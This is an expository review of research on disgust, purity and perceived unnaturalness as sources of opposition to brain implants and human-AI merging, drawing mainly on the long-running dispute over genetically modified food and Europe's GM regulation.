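# Disgust, Unnaturalness and Public Acceptance of Merging Humans with AI

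## What disgust, purity and unnaturalness are, and what human-AI integration means

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by recording brain activity and sometimes also stimulating the brain. Some BCIs sit on the scalp like a cap, and others need surgery. In the best-known medical use, a surgeon places electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed patient tries to move a hand, software reads the firing of nearby nerve cells and moves a cursor on a screen. Suppose a clinic offered the same implant to a healthy person who hoped to think faster. The operation and the risk of infection would be much the same, but instead of treating a disability, the implant would be an enhancement, meaning a technology used to raise a healthy person's abilities.

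Many people who welcome the first operation dislike the second. This is partly a sensible judgement about risk and benefit, since a paralysed person has far more to gain from the same surgery. But people also call such technologies creepy, degrading or against nature, and some say they would prohibit them however great the benefits. Researchers call this stance consequence-insensitive opposition and have studied it most closely in the case of genetically modified food. How much of public opinion these reactions explain depends on what they are, and on whether they cause disapproval or only accompany disapproval that has other causes.

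### Disgust and how psychologists measure it

Disgust is an emotion that makes people want to avoid whatever triggers it, often with nausea. There is little dispute about its usual triggers, which Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, list as bodily fluids and waste, decay, filth, animals such as insects and rats, and certain sexual acts. Its origin is more disputed. One theory traces disgust to the rejection of bitter food. Bitterness is a sign of plant poisons, and human newborns gape at it, as rats do. According to this theory, people later came to respond the same way to faeces, wounds and eventually wrongdoers. The rival theory holds that disgust evolved to keep people away from disease, and that it is triggered by signs of infection and by anything that reminds people of infection. This would explain why an act can disgust people even when it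 carries no risk of contagion.

Both theories would predict some disgust at brain surgery, which involves blood and an opened skull, but it is harder to see why either would predict disgust at software.

People vary in how easily they feel disgust, and psychologists measure this disgust sensitivity with questionnaires. The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues proposed four kinds of disgust, summarised in *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism*: core disgust at foods, smells and objects; "animal reminder" disgust, for instance at injections; interpersonal disgust at contact with strangers; and socio-moral disgust at broken norms. A later questionnaire, the Three Domains of Disgust Scale by Joshua Tybur and colleagues, measures pathogen, sexual and moral disgust. Respondents rate how disgusting they would find each item, from 0 to 6. *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity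 Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* (Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues, 2019) gives accidentally touching a person's bloody cut as an example of a pathogen item. The sexual items include hearing two strangers have sex, and the moral items include shoplifting a candy bar.

Stealing a candy bar is not physically revolting, so a person who rates this moral item a 6 may only mean that stealing is very wrong. If scores on the moral items correlate with moral opposition to a technology, that may show little more than that people who judge one thing harshly also judge other things harshly. Pathogen scores do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that bodily disgust is involved.

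### Purity and unnaturalness

Purity is the moral concern that some acts defile or degrade a body or a person even when nobody is harmed. The idea came into psychology from anthropology, and *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) traces it to interviews that Richard Shweder conducted in India and the United States. Chicago residents and Brahmin Indians both condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues then wrote stories designed to contain no harm, including one in which a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it, and found that people still treated the acts as moral offences. Moral foundations theory grew out of this work. It holds that humans have several innate moral mechanisms, one of which detects impurity and is especially tied to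 disgust. The other foundations in the original version were harm, fairness, loyalty and authority.

Perceived unnaturalness is the judgement that a thing or process violates nature. It can lower acceptance independently of any harm people expect. It overlaps with purity, but something can be unnatural without being defiling, such as a nylon shirt. Rozin (2005) asked Americans how natural various things were before and after people had altered them. The process of alteration affected their judgements more than the resulting content did. Inserting a single gene reduced judged naturalness more than domestication did, although domestication changes a species far more.

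If people think about the brain in the same way, they will judge an improvement in memory by how it was produced as well as by its size and side effects. An hour of practice, a pill and an electrode could all raise a test score by the same amount and still differ greatly in how natural they seem.

### Whether disgust causes condemnation

Landy and Goodwin separate three claims that people easily confuse. The elicitation hypothesis is that seeing a wrong makes people feel disgust. The amplification hypothesis is that feeling disgust makes people judge a wrong more harshly. The moralization hypothesis, the strongest of the three, is that disgust by itself can make people condemn an act they would otherwise consider neutral. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025) defines moralization in general as the process by which a preference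 becomes a value, a matter of right and wrong.

If only elicitation occurs, then disgust at a brain implant is a by-product of disapproval that people reached on other grounds, and a device that looked cleaner and involved no blood would not win them over. If amplification or moralization occurs, such a device might win them over.

There is reasonable evidence that moral violations elicit disgust. After reading about a moral violation, people were more likely to complete the fragment REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving", and more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift. One difficulty is that English speakers often say "disgusted" when they are angry. Whether disgust amplifies moral judgement is harder to test, because an act that disgusts people usually has other features they might object to. Researchers therefore try to produce incidental disgust, which comes from a source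 unrelated to the act being judged.

Early experiments reported that disgust made people's moral judgements harsher. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, "take" or "often". Those people then judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained the word. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues got harsher judgements from participants who sat near a foul-smelling novelty spray. Sitting at a filthy desk, writing about a disgusting memory and watching a film scene set in a revolting toilet had the same effect, but only in people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave participants a bitter drink and reported a very large effect.

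A later team repeated a study in which handwashing had softened moral judgements and found no effect, though their sample was large enough to be almost certain of detecting one of the original size. Landy and Goodwin collected every experiment they could find, published or not, for a total of 51 studies with 5,102 participants. Fifty of the studies tested amplification. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. At 0.11, disgust explains about 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgements.

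Landy and Goodwin's figure of 0.11 is probably too high and is best read as an upper bound. Published studies averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03, as one would expect if researchers tended not to publish null results. When Landy and Goodwin applied a statistical procedure that estimates the missing studies and fills them in, the effect fell to −0.01. They also find fault with the methods, because a participant seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for behaving badly, and that annoyance is already a kind of moral disapproval.

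Tastes and smells, however, seemed to affect moral judgment more than images did. Disgust also seemed to make neutral acts look slightly wrong (d = 0.21), but only 13 studies tested this, and the unpublished ones showed no reliable effect. The claim about taste relied heavily on Eskine's experiment, which had 57 participants and found effects of 1.09 against water and 1.22 against a sweet drink. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated it in eleven studies with 1,137 participants and published the results in 2020 in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Each person drank a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water, and rated from 0 to 100 how wrong six acts were, including taking bribes, shoplifting and eating one's own dead dog.

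The tonic disgusted people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, but it hardly changed their moral judgements. On a measure nearly identical to Cohen's d, people who drank it judged more harshly than those who drank water by 0.10 and less harshly than those who drank fruit punch by 0.05, and both confidence intervals included zero. Among participants who had not guessed the purpose of the study, those given the tonic did judge more harshly than those given water, by about 4.5 points. But fruit punch had almost the same effect, so if the drinks did anything, flavour explains it better than disgust does.

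Recent experiments have not restored support for the older claim. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 Chinese undergraduates rate the same acts while smelling fish, strawberry or plain water. Compared with strawberry, the fishy smell raised condemnation of harmful acts such as stepping on a kitten's tail. It did not change judgements of impure acts such as drinking urine, where moral foundations theory would predict the largest effect. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the comparison was with strawberry. Drug studies are also inconclusive. Liuzza and colleagues cite research in which suppressing nausea softened moral judgements, while Pratt and colleagues cite a pharmacological study as evidence that disgust does not drive condemnation.

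All of these experiments concern incidental disgust, such as disgust at a smell in the room, so they can't rule out an effect of disgust at the implant itself, which a person might feel at the thought of wires in the brain. That kind of disgust might affect judgments more, but it is much harder to isolate because making the implant more disgusting will probably also make it seem more dangerous. The limited evidence available suggests that it does not play a large role. Edward Royzman and colleagues gave people dilemmas in which incest would prevent a serious harm. People's beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than the strength of their disgust did.

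Pratt and colleagues similarly found that making a health behaviour seem harmful to other people caused participants to moralize it, and that disgust had no effect of its own.

### What a correlation with disgust sensitivity can show

Most studies of attitudes to new technology measure disgust with a questionnaire, rather than inducing it, and ask people what they think of the technology. Questionnaire studies tend to find a link between disgust and moral judgement in general. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) pooled 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. The experiments found a much smaller effect, which is a reason to ask what else the correlation might reflect.

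Harsh judgement could also lead to disgust, rather than the other way round. Landy and Goodwin observe that people often encounter disgusting things because somebody has broken a rule, such as the rule about cleaning up after one's dog. Someone who is strict about such rules will notice more violations and so be disgusted more often. A third factor, such as politics, could also explain the whole correlation between disgust and harsh judgement. Political conservatives score higher on disgust sensitivity and, under some conditions, are more punitive.

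The link between disgust and moral judgement may also reflect emotional sensitivity in general. In *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza found that sensitivity to many feelings, not only disgust, predicts extreme judgements of many kinds. In one study, these included judgements of merely imprudent acts, such as running in the rain or eating junk food. Liuzza and colleagues' findings partly challenge this explanation. Among their 632 participants, those more disgusted by body odour also condemned purity violations more, and this link was stronger than the one for harmful acts. Disgust sensitivity may therefore have some specific connection with purity, but the study was correlational and can't show which influences the other.

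In the taste replication, participants who found their drink more disgusting judged the six acts a little more harshly (a standardised association of 0.07, where Eskine had reported 0.53). But random assignment to the disgusting drink did not raise the ratings relative to fruit punch, so the correlation does not show that disgust caused the harsher judgements. Surveys that find disgust-sensitive people more opposed to brain implants have the same limitation. They should at least measure politics, general emotionality and perceived risk, but even then they would describe who objects without proving that disgust is the reason.

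### The dispute over purity

Gray and colleagues think purity is less clearly defined than disgust. They reviewed 158 psychology papers that defined it and found about nine different meanings, including respect for God, self-control, chastity, avoidance of germs and respect for the natural order. About 96% of the papers combined several of these in one definition. About three quarters defined purity, explicitly or implicitly, by contrasting it with harm. This is their main objection, because a category defined by what it leaves out can hold almost anything, which makes a theory about it very hard to refute. If one impure act doesn't fit the theory's predictions, the theory's defenders can always find another that does.

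In *Purity is still a problem*, DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff (2023) propose that people condemn "impure" acts because they see harm in them. In studies they cite, ratings of impurity and harm correlate above 0.86. They describe the harm as often abstract and indirect. For example, the Brahmins whom Shweder studied had dietary rules to follow after a death, and believed that eating chicken after a father's death would delay his reincarnation. They therefore thought the meal harmed the father, though an outsider would see no victim.

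Defenders of moral foundations theory had already answered an earlier form of this argument in a reply on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). They say that Gray's side attacks a version of the theory in which each moral mechanism works in isolation. Their own version is looser and allows people to see one act as both harmful and degrading, so finding that people see harm in an impure act does not refute it. In *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) go further, arguing that purity counts for more than harm even when people judge suicide, where the harm is obvious.

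A further reply is that people may report harm because they have already condemned the act and are looking for a reason. If "harm" includes a delayed reincarnation, or the damage that would follow if everyone behaved this way, it also risks becoming as vague as purity, the concept it was meant to replace. Gray and colleagues' strongest point is about measurement. Their review shows that psychologists have used the word "purity" too loosely, but it doesn't show that people have no separate sense of defilement. Research on genetically modified food includes a related dispute over whether disgust or perceived risk explains opposition. *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2016) argues for disgust.

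The measurement problem is serious for attitudes to human-machine technology. In a widely used purity questionnaire, people say whether an act is wrong because it is unnatural or disgusting. This combines purity, unnaturalness and disgust in one question, so a researcher cannot tell from a high score which of the three a person has in mind. Someone who says that an implant would degrade its user might have a distinct moral concern, or might expect a harm that is hard to put into words, such as the user losing the sense that their thoughts are their own. Evidence about safety could address the worry about harm but would probably do little to address the moral concern.

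### From worn devices to uploaded minds

Human-AI integration covers the different ways of coupling people with AI systems. The least invasive devices are worn, such as a headband that picks up the brain's electrical activity through the skull. The user can take the headband off, but its signal is blurred. Implants that record from the brain get a much clearer signal but require surgery. Other implants send current into the brain, as in deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and some adjust the current according to the activity they detect.

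Integration goes a step further when an AI system does part of the work. A speech implant may use a language model to guess which sentence a patient is trying to say, but the intention still begins in the patient's brain. Merging, at the far end of the range, would mean that an AI system worked as part of the person's own mind, and that the person experienced its output as memories or ideas rather than as messages from a machine. No existing device does this. Writers also imagine hybrids, people in whom artificial parts have taken over a large share of what the brain or body does, and uploaded minds, copies of a person's mental life that would run as software without a biological body.

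These forms of integration differ in several ways that do not all increase together from the mildest form to the most extreme. Implants require surgery, but the upload, in a sense, does not. Stimulation can change a person in ways that recording cannot. A worn device may serve a healthy gamer, while a deeply invasive one restores speech to someone who has lost it. The forms also differ in how reversible they are and how much of the thinking the machine does. If disgust is basically a defence against disease, it should be strongest for the implants in the middle of the range, which involve blood and an open wound. Unnaturalness might instead keep increasing all the way to the upload. A survey that finds more opposition to "merging with AI" than to a medical implant cannot show which of these differences people minded, because nearly all of them changed at once.

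Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people they serve intend or value. It is relevant to integration because some people have proposed merging with AI to keep humans safe as AI systems grow more capable.

### Wanting, tolerating and accepting the rules

Poll questions about these technologies often mix three attitudes: whether respondents want the technology for themselves, whether they would tolerate other people using it, and whether they accept the rules that govern it, including who may sell it, who pays, and whether an employer may demand it. When a respondent's attitudes differ across the three, a yes or no to whether they "support brain implants" is close to meaningless. A man with a horror of surgery may refuse an implant but be glad that his paralysed neighbour has one. A woman who would happily buy a memory implant may oppose a law that lets firms prefer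 applicants who have one.

Disgust probably bears most directly on whether people would merge with AI themselves, since they can avoid what repels them without asking anyone else to. Believing that nobody should merge with AI is a further step. Consequence-insensitive opposition includes that step because it is a demand for prohibition, so a poll about personal willingness cannot detect it.

The third attitude raises the question of legitimacy. A practice or rule is descriptively legitimate when people accept it as rightful, even if they dislike it, and normatively legitimate when they have good reason to accept it. If a public accepted a rule because a company misled it about the risks, the rule would have only descriptive legitimacy. A public might also reject a well-made rule out of revulsion, and the debate over human cloning drew wide attention to whether revulsion can itself be a good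 reason. Legitimacy also differs from popularity. Someone who loses a vote on whether to allow implants for healthy people can still find them repellent but regard the law as binding because the vote was fair, while someone who wanted the permissive law can think it illegitimate because the manufacturers wrote it.

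## Genetically modified food

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering a plant's DNA directly, often by adding a gene from another species, whereas conventional breeders cross plants and keep the best offspring. Farmers have grown GM crops commercially since the 1990s, and much American packaged food contains GM maize or soya. The major scientific bodies that have reviewed the evidence consider GM food no riskier to eat than other food. However, in a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 37% of American adults thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The gap was wider than on any other issue in the survey, including climate change and evolution.

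Psychologists have studied genetically modified food more closely than any other case in which they attribute opposition to disgust. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) starts from the observation that Americans hold strong views on the subject but know little about it. Americans had scored about ten points above chance on a true-or-false quiz about biotechnology, and in a later survey 54% said they knew very little or nothing. If these people were weighing risks against benefits, they had hardly any information to go on. Scott and colleagues suspected that many of them were applying a moral rule instead, and that disgust played a part, since it is so closely tied to food.

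### The survey questions and the first results

In the summer of 2013 they surveyed Americans online, matching the sample to the population on age, gender and income, and kept the 859 people who passed two attention checks. The main questions came from earlier work by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca on protected values, which are values that people say they will not trade for anything else. Respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

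- "I do not oppose this."
- It ought to be banned "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks."
- Allowing some of it is just as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- It would be wrong even in a country where nobody thought so.

Opposition counts as consequence-insensitive if the respondent agrees with the statement about prohibition, and researchers have since used the same wording to study attitudes to AI. Scott and colleagues called people absolutists if they opposed genetic engineering and agreed with that statement. The other two statements test for features that protected values usually have, and 80% of respondents gave the same answer to all three. The blog post *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025) quotes two items about money that the team added for a later survey. One measures whether respondents find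 it offensive to put a price on allowing the practice, and the other whether they find it morally wrong.

In the 2013 survey, 56 people gave contradictory answers, saying they accepted genetic engineering but also wanted it prohibited. Of the remaining 803, 64% opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of those opponents (about 45% of the 803) were absolutists.

Scott and colleagues measured disgust at GM food by describing people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and asking respondents to rate their disgust and anger from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5 for disgust, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. They measured general disgust sensitivity with the Disgust Scale–Revised, a 25-item questionnaire that does not mention biotechnology. Absolutists again scored highest and supporters lowest, but the difference between absolutists and other opponents was smaller on this questionnaire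 (d = 0.33) than in their reactions to the food (d = 0.53).

In three of the four scenarios, respondents were more disgusted when the person eating did not know that the food was modified. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply find the food contaminating, since the food is the same either way. Scott and colleagues suspected that the extra disgust was a response to the company's apparent deception, which would make it closer to moral anger than to revulsion at food.

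To check whether all strong moral objections involve disgust, they also asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins. On that issue, 72% of respondents were absolutists, but anger, not disgust, distinguished them from other opponents, the reverse of the result for GM food.

Finally, respondents said how strongly they supported five legal restrictions on GM food, such as a ban on all sales. Scott and colleagues analysed the answers with a regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. The factors included perceived risks and benefits, trust in institutions such as agricultural companies, politics, religiosity, education and feelings of connection to nature. Disgust at GM food had a standardised coefficient of 0.14, meaning that someone one standard deviation more disgusted than average wanted restrictions 0.14 standard deviations stricter.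 The coefficient for perceived risk was 0.53. General disgust sensitivity, tested in a separate regression, had a coefficient of 0.07 and was only just statistically significant. Perceived benefits, trust and political orientation made no reliable difference.

Even in the study that made the case for disgust, perceived risk predicted what people wanted the law to do almost four times as strongly as disgust did. Scott and colleagues thought that this comparison understated the effect of disgust. If people consider GM food dangerous partly because it disgusts them, then holding perceived risk constant removes some of the influence of disgust. When they fitted a model that allowed for this, the total effect of disgust rose to 0.34. Their point about the regression is fair, but the model assumes that disgust comes before the belief about risk, and a survey that measures both at once cannot test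 that assumption.

### Whether perceived harm explains opposition better

In *No Absolutism Here*, published in the same journal issue, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the data and concluded that opponents object to GM food because they believe it does harm. They could not find one anti-GM pamphlet, book or website that condemned the technology but conceded that it had benefits. Opponents say that it causes cancer and ruins the environment. Scientists may consider these beliefs false, but people can base a moral judgement on a harm that doesn't exist if they believe it does.

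Gray and Schein also distrusted the question about prohibition. They asked readers to consider whether child prostitution should be prohibited however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes because of the harm to children. A person may answer yes only because they cannot imagine the practice without the harm, so the answer doesn't show that harm is irrelevant to them.

Gray and Schein argued that perceived risk predicted support for regulation far better than disgust did. Across all respondents, the coefficients were 0.49 for risk and 0.09 for disgust. Among absolutists they were 0.56 and 0.08, and the latter was not statistically significant. By squaring such coefficients, Gray and Schein calculated that perceived risk explained over 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' views as disgust did. Absolutists' views on regulation also followed perceived risk more closely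 than other opponents' views did, which would be surprising if absolutists ignored consequences.

The original authors answered that Gray and Schein had misread the term. In research on protected values, an absolutist is someone who refuses to make trade-offs, and who may well also believe the practice is harmful. By this definition, child prostitution is a good example of an absolute prohibition even though people consider it harmful. They also pointed out that squaring coefficients gives the share of variation explained only when the predictors are unrelated. Disgust and perceived risk are related, and nearly all of their overlap had been counted toward risk. With a method designed for overlapping predictors, risk explained 30% of the variation and disgust 8%, a ratio of less than four to one. In their preferred model, which used the full sample and left out anger, the coefficients were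 0.13 for disgust and 0.45 for risk. Being an absolutist did not change the disgust coefficient, so they attributed the disappearance of the disgust effect among absolutists to the smaller sample.

They were right about the arithmetic, and the "30 times" figure should not be repeated. But in their corrected figures, perceived risk still predicts support for regulation much better than disgust does. Disgust better distinguishes absolutists from other opponents. In that comparison, the original authors gave disgust 2.7 times the weight of risk, and Gray and Schein conceded that disgust best predicts which opponents describe themselves as absolutists. Fear of harm seems to account for most of the demand for regulation, while disgust has more to do with how categorically people express their opposition.

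### Which feeling the questionnaires measured

Both sides had assumed that people who report disgust feel it. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, doubted this because English speakers use the word loosely. They studied 130 University of Pennsylvania students in three rounds, three weeks apart, so that nobody would connect the questions about disgust with those about technology. In one round, the students rated how disgusting they found seven situations from the pathogen part of the Three Domains of Disgust Scale, such as stepping on dog poop or standing near someone with body odour. In another, they rated the same situations for particular reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite, a crawling feeling on the skin and feeling "creeped out". In the last round, they said whether GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research should be restricted whatever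 their benefits and risks.

Ratings of "disgusting" correlated with absolute opposition to GM food at 0.25, much as Scott and colleagues would have predicted. Feeling creeped out also correlated with it at 0.25, but the combined score for nausea, gagging and loss of appetite correlated at only 0.03. In a follow-up survey, students took "creeped out" to mean unease about a possible threat. Royzman and colleagues concluded that ratings of "disgusting" had been measuring wariness of strange things that might be dangerous. The same wariness was associated with opposition to the three technologies taken together, including nuclear power, which suggests that it isn't specific to food.

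People who feel sick at the thought of a GM tomato may go on feeling sick whatever they learn about it, but people who find it creepy might relax as it becomes familiar. Royzman and colleagues therefore suggested explaining how genetic engineering works, to make it seem less mysterious, instead of listing its benefits. A brain implant could provoke either reaction, and a survey that asks only whether people find it disgusting would not show which.

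The study is limited by its small student sample and its use of a single question to measure creepiness. Scores on a purity questionnaire correlated with absolute opposition to GM food at 0.35, more strongly than creepiness did, though neither side made much of this result. Because the questionnaire mixes judgements of unnaturalness with judgements of disgust, the correlation may indicate that the opposition came from a belief about nature rather than any feeling.

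Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, called the conclusion premature. They welcomed the replication of the basic correlation but objected to the new measure. If disgust is a defence against disease, someone who sees red sores on a stranger's arm has reason to pull back but no particular reason to gag, so nausea would be a poor test of disgust in these situations. They also questioned whether the specific ratings captured separate emotions, and whether people who feel creeped out by body odour really feel threatened. When they asked people to choose between disgust, anger and fear as a response to GM food, people chose disgust more often than fear.

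Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, replied that nausea is what researchers look for to tell disgust from other feelings. They then tested what happens when people can choose from more than two or three emotions. They asked 922 people recruited online how they felt about genetically engineering plants and animals for food, and randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of answering.

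| How people answered | Absolutists who reported disgust | Everyone who reported disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between "angry" and "disgusted" | 73.3% | 62.2% |
| Chose one of twelve feelings, including "grossed out" | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Wrote freely about what they were thinking and feeling | 4.3% | 1.7% |

With only two options, even people who did not oppose GM food chose "disgusted" more often than not, which suggests that many picked the word because they had to pick something. Given twelve options, a third of the sample chose "neutral". Absolutists mostly chose "suspicious" (27%), "worried" (22%) or "bothered" (16%). Of those who answered in their own words, only 14% used any emotion word, and 60% of the absolutists wrote only about harm and risk.

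These figures rule out that most absolutists are conscious of disgust when they think about GM food, but they don't quite show that disgust is absent. "Grossed out" is a narrower term than "disgusted", and people asked to write down their thoughts about farming may not name their feelings. Thinking about genetic engineering in general is also less vivid than picturing someone drinking modified milk. The results give little support to creepiness as an explanation, since only 6% of absolutists chose it from the list of twelve and none mentioned it in writing.

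A modest correlation survives the dispute. People who rate unpleasant things as more disgusting tend to oppose GM food more absolutely, and this held up with a different questionnaire, a different sample and several weeks between the measurements. The feeling behind the correlation is probably a mixture of unease and dislike, with little nausea. Perceived risk is still a better predictor than disgust of which laws people want. None of these studies manipulated disgust at GM food, so none shows that it causes opposition, and the general experiments on disgust give little reason to expect that it does.

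### Absolutists in France, Germany and the United States

The finding that most opponents give the absolutist answer has held up better than the disgust explanation. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in three countries, 1,599 people in all. Absolutists made up 93.1% of opponents in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States. The researchers no longer called them absolutists but "consequence-insensitive", and described this insensitivity as something that opponents profess.

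Consequence-insensitive opponents were more likely than other opponents to say that the amount of genetic engineering made no difference and that it would be wrong in any country. The issue mattered more to them personally, and they were less willing to eat the food. They also favoured stricter policies and were more willing to take part in activism. Inbar and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the answer expresses a moral conviction. However, the comparison has a weakness, because there were so few other opponents in each country. If the three samples were about equal in size, France had only about thirty.

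The survey is also older than its publication date suggests. The same team presented closely matching figures at a conference in November 2019, in the slides *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019). In the slides, absolutists made up 53% of the whole American sample, 73% of the German and 85% of the French.

### Whether absolutists change their minds

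If people literally mean that GM food should be prohibited whatever its benefits, arguments about its benefits should not change their minds. Scott and colleagues tested this in a pilot study for their 2016 paper. Some of the 355 participants read and rated ten arguments for genetic modification before answering questions about prohibition, and the rest answered the questions first. One argument was that adding a source of vitamin A to rice could prevent blindness in poor countries. Absolutists, who would prohibit GM food whatever its benefits, made up 29% of those who read the arguments first and 35% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study was too small to detect a moderate effect, so it is weak evidence that arguments don't change absolutists' minds.

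The 2019 slides also report how people responded to two kinds of reply to moral objections, such as the charge that genetic engineering is unnatural or amounts to playing God. Up to 31% of absolutists changed their minds after hearing a reply to the moral objection itself, compared with no more than 18% after a reply about safety. This makes sense if the objection is sincere. If someone thinks that scientists have no right to move genes between species, saying that the resulting tomato is safe does not answer the objection. That person might reconsider on learning that genes sometimes move between species without human help. The result deserves some caution because the slides give neither the number of participants nor the wording of the arguments. Most absolutists kept their view after either reply.

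Better evidence comes from a demographically representative survey of 3,025 people in Germany, reported in Inbar and Waldhof's *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops* (2022). A large majority of opponents said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their views, as did a substantial minority of supporters, who would apparently allow the crops whatever the consequences. But when asked further questions, many of these people gave answers that were inconsistent with unconditional prohibition or permission. Inbar and Waldhof concluded that the absolutist answer expresses a strong moral belief and is not a literal statement of the policy a person wants. This is a substantial concession, because Inbar also co-wrote the 2016 paper.

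In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, Royzman's group reported five studies of the question of whether GM food should be prohibited even if its risks were minor and its benefits great. They found that most apparent absolutists either did not understand the question or could not give a valid answer. Someone who is convinced that GM food is poisonous may be unable to suppose that its risks are minor. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it as intended, almost no absolutists remained. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

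"Almost to zero" may be too low, because screening out everyone who cannot imagine safe GM food also removes some of the people most firmly opposed to it. Some respondents may also have understood the question but rejected it. Some people think it is wrong even to weigh certain things against each other, a reaction that *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing in farming, treats as a taboo. But after years of disagreement, both research groups had reached much the same conclusion. Professed absolutism can change, and the 45% in the original survey is not an estimate of how many Americans would refuse GM food in all circumstances. Many of those respondents were probably already eating it, because GM maize and soya are common in American packaged food.

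An absolutist answer still shows how strongly a person feels, which matters in politics. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) found in a representative German survey that opponents of GM food were more absolutist than supporters, and more willing to give money to keep it out than supporters were to bring it in. A government will therefore hear more from opponents, even if many of them would drop their opposition in a hypothetical case where GM food was safe and useful.

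### How much of European law public aversion explains

Widespread public aversion to genetic engineering is evidently not enough to produce a ban. More than half of the Americans surveyed said they would prohibit it, yet the United States permits it. *Overcoming Consumer Resistance to Genetically Modified Foods* (Hingston and Noseworthy, 2018) reports that about 70% of processed food there contains GM ingredients. The American case is therefore evidence against attributing Europe's strict laws on GM crops to public revulsion.

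The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. This halt is called a de facto moratorium because no law required it. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Public distrust of officials strongly influenced the timing. American GM soya began arriving in Europe in 1996, the same year in which the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Officials had spent years insisting that the beef was safe, so few people now trusted their assurances about GM food. Environmental groups campaigned hard against the imports, and supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients from their own products.

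The EU's moratorium on approving GM crops shut out produce from countries that had adopted them, and the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. By then the EU had replaced the moratorium with a system of approvals and labels. Since 2004, sellers have had to label food made from GM crops even if the finished product contains no altered DNA, as with refined oil. Accidental traces of up to 0.9% do not require a label.

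The labelling rules probably did severely curtail sales, as Hingston and Noseworthy say, but the fall in sales does not measure shoppers' disgust. Many shops and manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label, so most Europeans never had to choose between a labelled product and an unlabelled one. The rules also exempt meat, milk and eggs from labelling when the animals ate GM feed. European farmers depend on imported soya, most of which is modified, and a label on nearly every pork chop would have been very awkward for them. This exemption is hard to explain if aversion to contamination shaped the law.

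Growing GM crops is a separate matter from eating them. Scott and colleagues note that by 2015 eight European countries had used a safeguard clause in EU law to stop farmers planting particular crops. A directive passed that year allowed governments to ban cultivation for reasons unrelated to safety, such as farm policy, and more than half of them did so in all or part of their territory. Some of these reasons matter to the public too. The review *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* lists worries about patents, small farmers and global inequality alongside the wish for natural food. A person with these worries may oppose GM crops without finding them repellent. The same review reports that moral concerns influence attitudes to GM food more in North America and Asia than in Europe. If moral aversion explained Europe's stricter laws, one would expect the opposite. The three-country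 survey found more absolutists in France and Germany than in the United States, but twenty years of bans, labels and campaigns may have contributed to that difference.

No study measures how much public aversion, distrust, trade and campaigning each contributed to these laws. A reasonable reading is that aversion made restrictions popular and easy for politicians to support, while the other three did more to determine their timing and scope. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, a review of the prospects for related technology in Africa, describes European opposition as also influencing African countries.

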